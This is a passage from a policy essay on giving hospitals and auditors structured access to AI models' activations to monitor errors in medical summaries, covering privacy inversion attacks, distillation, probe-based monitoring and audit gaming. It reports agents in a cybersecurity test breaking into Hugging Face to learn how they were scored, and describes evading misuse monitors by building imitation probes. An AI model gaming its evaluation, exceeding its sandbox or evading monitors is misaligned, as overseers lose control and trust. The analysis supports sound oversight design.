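OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire specialises in studying what models compute internally, so its work may well involve activations. The pilots are limited in time and scope. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks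 on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests.

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's offer fell far short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it didn't meet the pledge, but he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the offer. The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a company can offer less in the contract than it promised. Apollo Research did obtain the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, much as the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to do.

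### An investigation after an incident

Outsiders can also investigate after something has gone wrong, which is closer to what a medical regulator would do about the penicillin line. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

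These findings concern what the agents did, what they communicated and what goals they seemed to have. Investigators can often establish this from logs of actions, messages and written reasoning, so good logs may be more useful than activations when an agent misbehaves over many steps. But an invented allergy is a single wrong line, with no series of actions and perhaps no written reasoning, so the model's activations at that word could be the only evidence of what went wrong inside it.

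### How bank supervisors treat secret models

For decades, banks have used models they can't fully inspect. A bank may decide who gets a loan using a credit score from a company that won't reveal the formula. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, saying they expected banks to validate vendors' models as well as their own.

The guidance allowed for cases where a vendor does not give a bank full access to its code. In those cases, the bank should ask the vendor for evidence about the model's design, limits and test results, and rely more on tests that don't require the code. For example, it could raise an applicant's income while keeping everything else the same and see how the score changes, or compare the score with another model's. It should then compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers, and have a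 plan in case the vendor withdraws the product.

This approach is attractive for a hospital because a vendor's secrecy doesn't excuse the organisation using the model. A bank that can't get enough evidence about a model has to limit its use of the model or find another one, which gives vendors a commercial reason to supply the evidence. US banking agencies can also legally examine companies that perform certain services for banks, so they don't have to get all their information through the bank. Neither the bank's obligation nor the agencies' power depends on access to activations.

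But errors are easier to detect in a bank's model than in a hospital's. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans and its model predicts that 2% of the borrowers will default. If 300 default instead of 200, the bank knows that the model underestimated the risk, and it knows which borrowers defaulted. A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries learns that one was wrong only if somebody checks it against the record, or if a patient or doctor notices the error.

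The outside tests that SR 11-7 recommended are also easier to run on a credit model, which may use a few dozen facts, than on a summariser that reads several hundred pages. The banking precedent therefore supports holding the deployer responsible and demanding evidence from vendors, but it doesn't show that outside tests are enough for a language model.

### Data recorders in cars

Vehicle rules are the closest precedent for recording what happens inside a machine. The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. The recorder, which the driver can't switch off, keeps measurements such as speed and braking from shortly before, during and just after a crash. The data must be anonymous, and national authorities may use it only for accident research and analysis.

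US federal rules let manufacturers choose whether to fit a recorder, but specify what it must capture if they do. Manufacturers that fit one must also make sure a tool for reading the data is commercially available. This requirement is worth copying, because a record of internal signals is of little use if only the company under investigation can read it.

Legislators chose a short list of measurements that investigators needed from cars and specified the format. Car makers can comply without revealing how their engines or braking software work. A rule for AI could similarly require a vendor to keep, for each summary, the exact input, the model version and the score from an approved monitor, without requiring access to the model's weights.

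Activations are harder to interpret than the data in a car's event recorder. A speed of 80 kilometres per hour means the same in every car, and investigators don't need to train a classifier to interpret it. But the 4,000th number in a layer of one vendor's model has no fixed relation to the 4,000th number in another's, and its role may change when the vendor updates the model. There is also far more data to store. A recorder that saved ten measurements ten times a second for 20 seconds would store 2,000 numbers, compared with nearly 200 million activations for a 300-token summary from a large model. Regulators would have to agree on which scores to record before they could write a comparable standard, and they have no such agreement for medical errors.

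The sudden deceleration in a crash also triggers the recorder to save its data. There is no comparable trigger when a model mistakenly writes "penicillin" in a summary. The error may not be discovered for months, if ever, so the vendor or hospital would have to keep the information needed to reconstruct every summary, including the correct ones.

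## What could vendors and patients lose if activations were exposed?

Keeping enough data to reconstruct every summary means keeping many patient records. If that data includes activations, it may also reveal some of the vendor's secrets. Vendors therefore have serious objections to an access rule, but most of these objections apply only when raw activations leave the vendor's systems. The risks are much smaller if the vendor runs the monitor itself and sends the hospital only a score.

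| Possible harm | Vendor sends only a score | Raw activations leave the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals learn the model's size | Very unlikely | Certain for width, and for depth if the vendor sends every layer |
| Rivals train an imitation | Very unlikely | Probably easier, by an unknown amount |
| Outsiders recover patients' records | Only if the vendor stores activations and someone steals them | Possible for any recipient |
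| Attackers learn to evade misuse monitors | Unlikely | Possible |
| Extra engineering work | Yes | Yes, and more of it |

### The size of the model

Vendors usually keep secret how many layers a model has and how wide it is (how many numbers make up one token's activation at one layer). Rivals could use these figures to estimate what the model costs to run.

Raw activations reveal the width immediately, because anyone can count the numbers. If the vendor sends every layer, they reveal the depth as well. A rule of thumb for standard models then gives the approximate number of weights:

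weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The rule estimates about 64 billion weights for a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has those dimensions and 70.6 billion weights. The rule can be far off for models that use only some of their weights for each token.

Outsiders have obtained such figures without any activations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary customer access to recover the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. That layer turns the last activation into a score for every token. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish, and estimated that copying its final layer would cost under $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted what they took. They saw no obvious way to extract more than the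 final layer and no immediate practical use for it.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. By July 2026, most commercial vendors returned only the probability of the token the model had chosen, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers could still estimate the width of 32 open models to within 23% on average. They could estimate depth and number of weights only to within about 53%, and only for models with at least 3 billion weights. Their method cost 12 to 190 times as much as the earlier one and typically used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens.

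These restrictions limit hospitals' use of token entropy, which depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose. However, the measure that did well on endoscopy images with MedGemma-27B needs only the probability of each chosen token, which the restricted interfaces still return.

Losing the weights would be far worse for a vendor than revealing its model's size. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal data, such as the products of weights and activations, may let someone reconstruct the weights, but they think sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a significant security risk. A rule that allowed all internal data except weights would therefore be too crude. For most probes, a vendor could provide activations from a single layer, which would reveal the model's width but not its depth.

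### Imitating the model

A rival can also copy what a model does without learning its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, is legitimate when a developer uses it on its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it on Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025.

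Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, and TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly. In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the vendors' case and named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The general claim now has support from outside the vendors, but Anthropic is still the only source for its counts of exchanges and accounts.

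If these accounts are right, imitators can do a lot with text alone. Activations would probably help them further, since developers sometimes shrink their own models by training a smaller one to match the larger one's activations as well as its outputs. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) shows that outsiders can also learn from lists of numbers. It describes cheap and accurate imitations of commercial OpenAI and Cohere models that convert text into such lists for search. But those lists are the models' entire output, whereas a language model's activations are only a step towards its text.

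Vendors make a similar argument about the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which they hide from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, described an attempt to extract this reasoning and argued that it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. That is plausible, but reasoning is only loosely comparable to activations because it is text that an imitator can train on directly. None of this evidence measures how much an imitator would gain from having activations as well as text.

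The amount of data matters too. The campaigns alleged by Anthropic involved about 700 times as many exchanges as Stanford's ChatEHR had sessions in its first three months. An imitator would also learn little from one hospital's summaries about writing software, one of the main abilities the campaigns allegedly targeted. A device maker that served hundreds of hospitals would be a bigger concern, though the vendor would know its identity and have a contract with it.

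Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their defences are working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data collected by imitators by around 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The vendors are the only source for these figures. If the figures are accurate, vendors have an understandable reason to resist exporting raw activations, though not to withhold a score, because raw activations could give imitators a new source of data as they lose existing ones.

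### Recovering a patient's record

Activations are not anonymous, although they look like meaningless numbers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the assumption of anonymity as typical of systems that run a model's first layers on the user's device and send only activations to a server.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained a model to turn embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole passages, back into text. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and it could recover full names from clinical notes. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, then proved a more general result for the standard design of language model. If s and s′ are two different input texts and r is the activation at the last token, then with probability one

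s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′).

Two records that differ by one word, such as "mother" instead of "patient", almost certainly produce different final activations. Researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no pair with matching activations.

They then recovered the texts themselves. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so someone who has the model can test possible first tokens until one produces the exposed activation, then move on to the second. This method recovered every token of 100 prompts on GPT-2 Small, a very old model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, ten tokens took about nine minutes. At that rate, a 200,000-token patient record would take four months on one chip, but a name and date of birth on the first line, perhaps 20 tokens, would take less than 20 minutes.

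A device maker or auditor who received only activations could still recover much of the text of a prompt, even if the hospital's vendor never handed over the model. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They collected activations for about 9,500 general prompts of their own and trained a small translation model to turn activations back into text. On their main measure, the F1 score for matching the original tokens, the method scored 91 out of 100 on long mental-health questions put to Llama-3.3-70B. It scored only 60 on programming questions, which were less like the training prompts, and it sometimes left out whole sentences.

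With access to the model's weights, Dong and colleagues recovered a medical question of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of a smaller Llama model, with an F1 score of 87. They tried four defences, including adding noise and storing numbers less precisely. Each either failed to stop the attack that works without weights or made the model much less useful. The researchers list a dishonest safety auditor among the possible attackers. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes how a server that receives activations can reconstruct a user's input while appearing to follow the rules.

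The attacks by Dong, Nikolaou and their colleagues used activations from every position in the text they recovered. A monitor for the penicillin summary could use only the activations at the summary's 300 tokens, not the record's. This would expose less, since Nikolaou and colleagues had no efficient way to recover a whole prompt from its last activation. However, their proof implies that the last activation still contains the information needed to identify the prompt, so a vendor shouldn't promise that the summary's activations are anonymous.

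Token probabilities carry some of the same risk. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a model's highest token scores reveal details of the input unrelated to the question. Probes trained on only 100 examples could predict some of these details better than chance. The scores a model produced when it wrote "penicillin" might therefore contain information about a diagnosis that the summary left out.

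### Why activations count as health data

A hospital or vendor should treat stored activations as health data because outsiders can turn them back into records. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, protects identifiable health information in any form. That protection ends if the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifiers, including names and most dates, or if an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Activations computed from a full record would not meet the first condition if they still contained the patient's name, and the experiments on recovering text make the second hard to meet. A vendor that processes records for a hospital must generally sign an agreement to protect them, and that agreement should cover the activations too.

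The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and gives health data extra protection. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A device maker without the model's weights might therefore argue that activations are anonymous in its hands. But Dong and colleagues recovered text from activations without the weights, so the argument is weak for any recipient who can also collect activations for its own prompts.

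Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should carry the same legal duties as the text they were computed from. Hamburg's data protection commissioner considers that a model's weights are not personal data, but they point out that this opinion concerns what a model keeps from its training, not the activations it computes for a particular patient. If a hospital had to delete a patient's record, it would then also have to make sure any activations saved from it were deleted.

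This does not make monitoring unlawful or especially risky. The vendor already receives the record as text, so computing a score from the activations and then discarding them exposes nothing new. Sending the activations to the hospital would reveal something about the model, but nothing about the patient that the hospital doesn't already know. The privacy risk comes from storing activations for a long time or sharing them with new recipients, such as an auditor. An auditor who tests the model before sale can avoid this risk by using invented patients.

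### New targets for attackers

A model's activations normally exist only briefly, in the memory of the vendor's chips. A hook that copies them elsewhere gives thieves something new to steal. An intruder who took over a device maker's account could also send prompts and collect the resulting activations, which is the data needed to imitate the model or try to recover patients' records.

Activations could also help people get around a vendor's defences. For example, someone who could read activations from the layer that Google's cyberattack probes use might build a similar probe, then reword a request until their own probe no longer flagged it. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to a vendor's safety classifiers could similarly reveal the classifiers' weaknesses. A score for invented allergies would be of little use to such an attacker.

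Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues argued earlier that a company's own employees may be a greater risk, because rivals regularly try to hire them. Vendors already accept the risk from employees, and technical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk from evaluators.

### What a hook would cost

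Computing a score takes almost no computation beyond running the model. Sending raw activations is more demanding because they take up far more space than the text.

Most of the cost is likely to be engineering work. Vendors run many customers' requests through the same chips at once, so the software would have to separate each patient's activations, and a mistake could send one patient's data to the wrong hospital. The vendor would also have to keep the format stable, warn device makers about updates and help them when something broke. If a hospital rented the model through a cloud company, that company would have to support the hook too. Charnock and colleagues note that vendors may lack staff with the experience or time to set up safeguards for outside evaluators. They suggest common standards and a dedicated contact person, which would also help with a hook.

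Google's probes show that a large vendor can afford to monitor activations in a public product, but not what it would cost to support hundreds of outside customers. Only vendors can know that, so if one says a hook would be too expensive, the regulator should ask for figures. If the cost were prohibitive, patients could lose too, because a vendor might ban medical use of its best model and hospitals would have to use one that made more mistakes.

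### When the law can force disclosure

A vendor can't block a rule by calling its activations a trade secret. The leading US case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned data that Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them. But the outcome depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

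Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark data as secret and guaranteed that it would stay confidential. The government could owe compensation if it broke that promise. From 1978, the law stated in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data. If Monsanto still chose to apply, it could not reasonably expect secrecy beyond those terms. The Court considered this a fair exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

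By the same reasoning, Congress could probably make access to activations a condition of supplying models for medical devices, if it set out the terms beforehand. Changing the terms later would be riskier. For example, if a vendor had sent the FDA a confidential master file about its model and the agency then showed the file to device makers, the vendor might have a good claim for compensation.

The law is less certain for a vendor that sells a general-purpose model and has never sought permission to market it for medical use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply the Monsanto reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special government benefit. A vendor could argue that selling access to a language model is more like selling raisins than pesticides. That argument would be much weaker if the rule applied only to vendors that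 chose to supply medical devices.

EU law is more straightforward about disclosure to authorities. Its trade secrets directive treats obtaining a secret as lawful when EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities and notified bodies to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

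Article 78's protection is less clear for activations that a vendor gave to a device maker under Article 25(4). A device maker is not an authority, and it might work with the vendor's competitors. The vendor would therefore need confidentiality terms in the contract, including limits on who could see the activations and how long the device maker could keep them.

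## How could access be given without handing over the model?

Confidentiality terms limit only what a device maker may do with activations it already has. A vendor can reduce the risk further through structured access, which means keeping the model on its own machines and letting outsiders run only certain kinds of inspection. Forms of structured access differ in how much information leaves the vendor and how much the hospital must take on trust.

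### From structured access to access levels

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes letting people use a running model without giving them the file that contains its weights. This is an alternative to publishing the weights or keeping everything about the model secret. The developer can later withdraw access to the running model, but it can't take back a file that people have copied.

Shevlane's main concern was misuse, but he also considered researchers who want to study a model's internals. They could send the developer a program that automates their analysis, and the developer would run it and return the results. Or the developer could give trusted researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others copy the model. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggested special logins for such researchers. Shevlane accepted that structured access gives developers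 a lot of power over who can study their models, and suggested that governments could require a minimum level of access.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access researchers needed. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting background information such as training data. They recommended that vendors build "research APIs" that would return token scores, allow fine-tuning and keep old versions of a model available. They left out activations and weights because these were sensitive and the methods for using them were immature. None of the interfaces that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered at the time gave access to activations.

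The point about immaturity is weaker now that Google and Anthropic use activations to monitor their own models. Sensitivity is still a concern, but how serious it is depends on which activations a vendor provides and to whom.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues turned these ideas into a scale of three access levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. They matched the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative".

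| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Granted by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and written reasoning, versions from during training, versions without safety training, and the ability to turn safety filters off | Instructions given to the model, an outline of its training data, at least 20 business days | Black-box access before release, sometimes for a week or less |
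| AL2 | AL1 plus token probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning and the safety filters' responses | Details of the vendor's own tests, at least 20 business days | Most of the model access, from different vendors at different times |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom goal and full access to the safety filters | Detailed training data, full internal test reports, more than 20 business days | No white-box tests of closed models by outside evaluators |

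In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) considered on-site evaluation preferable but not yet feasible. OpenAI has since agreed to host a team from Apollo Research for four months. That is much longer than 20 business days, although a longer stay doesn't guarantee access to activations.

The scale is ambiguous about the kind of access a hospital would need. Charnock and colleagues describe reading some activations as grey-box access, but they list activations only under AL3. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts selected activations in AL2. This version suits medicine better, because a probe may need only one layer and does not need gradients. A law that required "AL2" would cover such a probe under one version of the scale but not the other,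 so it would be safer for the law to name the activations explicitly.

### Six designs

Both versions of the scale are meant for evaluators who study a model for a limited time. A hospital that needs a warning with every summary must choose a design that can run continuously.

| Design | What leaves the vendor | Trust required | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital runs an open model | The whole model | Very little, since the hospital can check everything itself | In ordinary use |
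| The vendor sends raw activations | Thousands of numbers per token for each layer | The vendor trusts the recipient not to misuse them, and the recipient trusts that they are genuine | Technically simple, but sensitive |
| An auditor's code runs beside the model | The results of the code | The vendor trusts the code, and the auditor trusts the vendor or the maker of a secure chip | Works with open models; secure chips are at the pilot stage |
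| The vendor runs the hospital's probe | One number per probe | The hospital trusts the vendor to run the probe correctly | Uses existing methods |
| The vendor runs its own monitor | One risk score | The hospital trusts the vendor to build, run and report on the monitor | Vendors already do this for misuse |
| The vendor adds a cryptographic proof | The score and the proof | The hospital trusts the mathematics and whoever validated the monitor | Research |

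A hospital that runs an open model has full white-box access and needs no law to get it. The main difficulty is running the model. Llama-3.3-70B needs about 141 GB of memory at two bytes per weight, not counting memory for patients' records. The hospital is also limited to models whose developers publish their weights.

A vendor with a closed model can't safely give copies of its weights to a few trusted customers. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of accidental exposure.

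Sending raw activations is less drastic, but Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could work out the weights approximately. The model's last step, which turns the final activation h into token scores z, shows how:

z = U h

U is a table of weights. If h has 8,192 entries, an outsider who collected both h and z for 8,192 tokens, only about 6,000 words of text, could normally solve for the whole of U. The same calculation would not work with an interface that returned a single middle layer, because the interface would not expose both the input and the output of any one step.

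Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft. But their category includes weights and architecture as well as activations, and the theft they describe is of weights and designs, so the rating is a poor guide to the risk of sharing one layer's activations. They based their ratings on workshops and existing research, and call them indicative. Google supported the project.

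### Sending code to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service, lets people study large open models without downloading them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes code that reads or changes activations at chosen points. Software called NNsight converts the code into a list of operations and sends the list to the server that hosts the model. The server carries out the operations as the model runs and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. Several researchers can share one copy of the model.

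In one example, a researcher uses three lines of code to give Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and set three of the numbers inside layer 16 to 10. This can make the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth".

A device maker could use the same method to check the penicillin summary. Its code would read the activations from one layer at each of the summary's 300 tokens, apply a probe and return only the highest score. The activations, about 2.5 million numbers, would stay on the server.

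Anyone can download NDIF's models, so NDIF doesn't have to keep them secret. A vendor of a closed model would have to restrict what the code could return, or an auditor could save the weights. Limiting the size of the results would make saving the weights much harder. The weights of a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B contain about 1.1 trillion bits, so code that could return only one 32-bit number per run would need about 35 billion runs to extract them.

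A size limit would not protect small secrets, such as the number of layers, so somebody would also have to review the auditors' code. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal by OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. Auditors would write their code using a mock model and mock data, and the vendor would then run it on the real model and data. Hurel and colleagues also recommend interfaces restricted to a defined task, credentials that expire automatically and reviews of query patterns.

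The auditor's code could also run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't normally read. An enclave can produce a signed statement of which software it is running, so the vendor and the auditor can both check that nobody has replaced the agreed program. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses as its main example a pilot by Trask and colleagues, in which the evaluator could run only benchmark tests and could see the model's architecture but not its weights. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved had to be online at the same time. That is acceptable for a scheduled audit, but not for a hospital that needs summaries day and night.

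### Running the hospital's probe

If the hospital wants only a probe's score, it doesn't need to send code at all. It can send the vendor the probe's list of weights, w, also called a direction. The vendor multiplies w and the activation h entry by entry, adds up the results and returns

w · h = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + … + w_d h_d,

where d is the width of the model.

Suppose the width is only 3 and the activation is h = (2, −1, 3). If the hospital sends w = (0.5, 1, 0.2), it receives 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6. Infinitely many activations would give the same result, so the hospital has learned very little about h. But if it sends (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it receives 2, −1 and 3, which is the whole activation.

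The directions don't have to be so obvious. Any three will do, as long as none is a combination of the other two, because they give three equations for three unknowns. In general, if the rows of a square table W are d independent directions and y is the list of products, then

y = W h, so h = W⁻¹ y.

The vendor therefore has to cap the number of probes. If the model's width is 8,192, 20 probes would give the hospital 20 equations for 8,192 unknowns. But a cap on each request would not be enough, because the same text produces the same activations apart from rounding. The hospital could submit one record 410 times with 20 new directions each time and collect 8,200 equations, which is more than the number of unknowns.

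The cap has to apply to each input, no matter how often or from which account the hospital submits it. The vendor can enforce this most easily by making hospitals register their probes in advance. If a hospital could register 20 new probes a month, it would need 34 years to collect 8,192 products for one record, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then. Hospitals that shared their results could go faster, so the vendor should also watch for groups of accounts that submit the same text.

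The total should stay well below the model's width, because the numbers in an activation tend to vary together and someone who knew the usual patterns could estimate h from far fewer than 8,192 products. Even one probe could be harmful if it imitated the vendor's own detector for cyberattacks. So the vendor should ask what each probe is for and test it before switching it on.

The hospital also has to find a good w without seeing the activations. It could send its clinicians' labels to the vendor, which would train the probe on its own machines. The vendor already has the records and summaries, so only the labels would be new to it. The trained w should stay on the vendor's machines, because the weights of a linear probe are typically a mixture of the activations in its training examples. The hospital could instead use Bakker and Louizos' method to train a portable probe on an open model,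 but the vendor would then have to return 300 angles per summary, which reveal far more than one score.

Having the vendor run the hospital's probe is a good compromise. The hospital decides what counts as an error and where to set the threshold, while the vendor keeps its activations. But the hospital can't tell whether the vendor used the right activations, or any activations at all.

### Is the score real?

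This problem is worse when the vendor builds the monitor. That design reveals the least about the model, but the vendor chooses the training examples, runs the monitor and reports the results. A dishonest vendor could return low scores to make its product look safe, and an honest one could update the model but forget to update the monitor. The hospital couldn't tell which had happened, because in both cases the warnings wouldn't match the errors.

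The hospital can detect this by comparing the scores with errors that clinicians find. If a monitor catches about 80% of errors, the hospital needs roughly 100 real errors to estimate that figure to within 8 percentage points. At the error rate Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes, clinicians would have to check about 6,800 sentences to find that many.

That is a lot of work, but it tests how well the score catches errors, which matters most to the hospital. If the vendor secretly computed the score from text alone and it caught just as many errors, patients would be no worse off. A regulator investigating a vendor has more reason to care where the score came from, because the regulator may be using it as evidence of what happened inside the model.

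Spot checks could provide that assurance, if someone stored the input, score and version numbers for each summary. The vendor would also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version of the model and the monitor, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. An auditor would then choose summaries at random and repeat the calculation under supervision. If a fraction f of the scores were false, the chance of finding at least one in n checks would be

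1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the scores were false, 300 checks would find at least one false score about 95% of the time. But they would probably miss a single embarrassing score that a vendor had falsified.

The auditor also has to know that the vendor provides the same model for the audit as for the hospital. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. This is easy to do and would help honest vendors keep accurate records, but a dishonest vendor could attach the hospital model's identifier to a different model. Fingerprints have the same weakness unless the auditor or an enclave can check the file that is actually running.

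A zero-knowledge proof could close this gap. It lets one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The vendor would commit in advance to a particular model and monitor, then prove that together they gave the penicillin summary a score of 0.91. The hospital could check the proof without seeing any weights or activations.

Proving a model's calculations is difficult because there are so many of them, and proving a calculation generally takes far more work than doing it. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token, so writing a 300-token summary takes about 21 trillion, and reading the patient's records takes many more. Charnock and colleagues think tools of this kind must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

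Proving only the last step, in which a linear probe does 8,192 multiplications per token, would take much less computation. But then the vendor could feed false activations into a genuine probe. Even a complete proof would show only that the stated monitor ran. If the monitor missed half of all invented allergies, it would still miss them with a valid proof, so the hospital would still need to check summaries against records.

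### Protecting the tests as well as the model

Most of these designs protect the vendor's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluators need protection too, because a vendor that sees a test can prepare for it. They call this the problem of mutual privacy. Let P_vendor and P_evaluator be what each side wants to keep private, and R_vendor and R_evaluator what each side needs from the other. The problem arises when both overlaps contain something:

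P_vendor ∩ R_evaluator ≠ ∅ and P_evaluator ∩ R_vendor ≠ ∅.

An evaluator may need activations that the vendor wants to keep secret. The vendor may insist on watching the evaluator's work to make sure nobody steals the model, and could then see the test records.

Suppose clinicians prepare a test of 500 short patient records that tend to make models invent allergies. If the vendor kept a copy and trained its next model on the records, that model could pass the test and still invent allergies for other patients. The clinicians would have to write a new set.

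Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and the cars polluted more outside those tests. An AI vendor would not need software to detect an evaluation, because it usually knows when one is taking place and runs the model on its own machines.

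Evaluators currently have little protection beyond a vendor's promise not to log their queries, and they may have no way to check that the vendor keeps it. For this reason, the creators of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

Some forms of structured access make the problem worse by revealing the audit to the vendor. If the vendor has to approve an auditor's code, it learns how the audit works. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs also assume that the vendor can see the whole audit. And if a hospital gives the vendor its probe to run, the vendor could train the model until the probe stops raising warnings, even if the model still makes errors. The hospital could guard against this by keeping a second, text-based monitor that the vendor never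 sees.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and pass on only the results. This requires no new technology, but vendors would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. Enclaves might eventually do the same job. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method for proving that a vendor had not logged an evaluator's queries, but the law can help. The European Commission, for example, has the power to make vendors turn off such logging.

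There are good arguments for letting vendors see more of how their models are tested. A secret test may be a bad one, and outsiders can't criticise it if they can't read it. Vendors also know their models best. After METR's predecessor, ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation scheme could check the quality of evaluators, and that giving evaluators more information about the model would provide many of the benefits of working together. They accept that evaluators might waste time rediscovering things the vendor already knew.

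For medical summaries, the best compromise is to publish the method and keep the test records secret. Vendors should know what counts as an invented allergy and how the evaluator scores it, which a few examples can show them. The evaluator can publish each set of records once it has a replacement.

Hospitals also have an advantage over most evaluators, because they send the vendor thousands of ordinary records. They can mix in records for a few invented patients, and the vendor will find it hard to tell which summaries are part of a test. The invented records must look real, so they should avoid obviously fake details, such as a hospital at 456 Care Road in Health City. The hospital must also keep them out of its actual patient records.

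## Which rule, if any, should regulators adopt?

Structured access would address many of the vendors' security objections, but a regulator still has to decide whether to require access at all. Most published arguments about this are about audits, and they don't necessarily apply to a monitor that checks every summary in a hospital.

### Outputs first, or internals first

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are insufficient. Nobody can try every input, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and a vendor that knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who see only outputs also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A weak audit can also do harm by making people trust a system too much.

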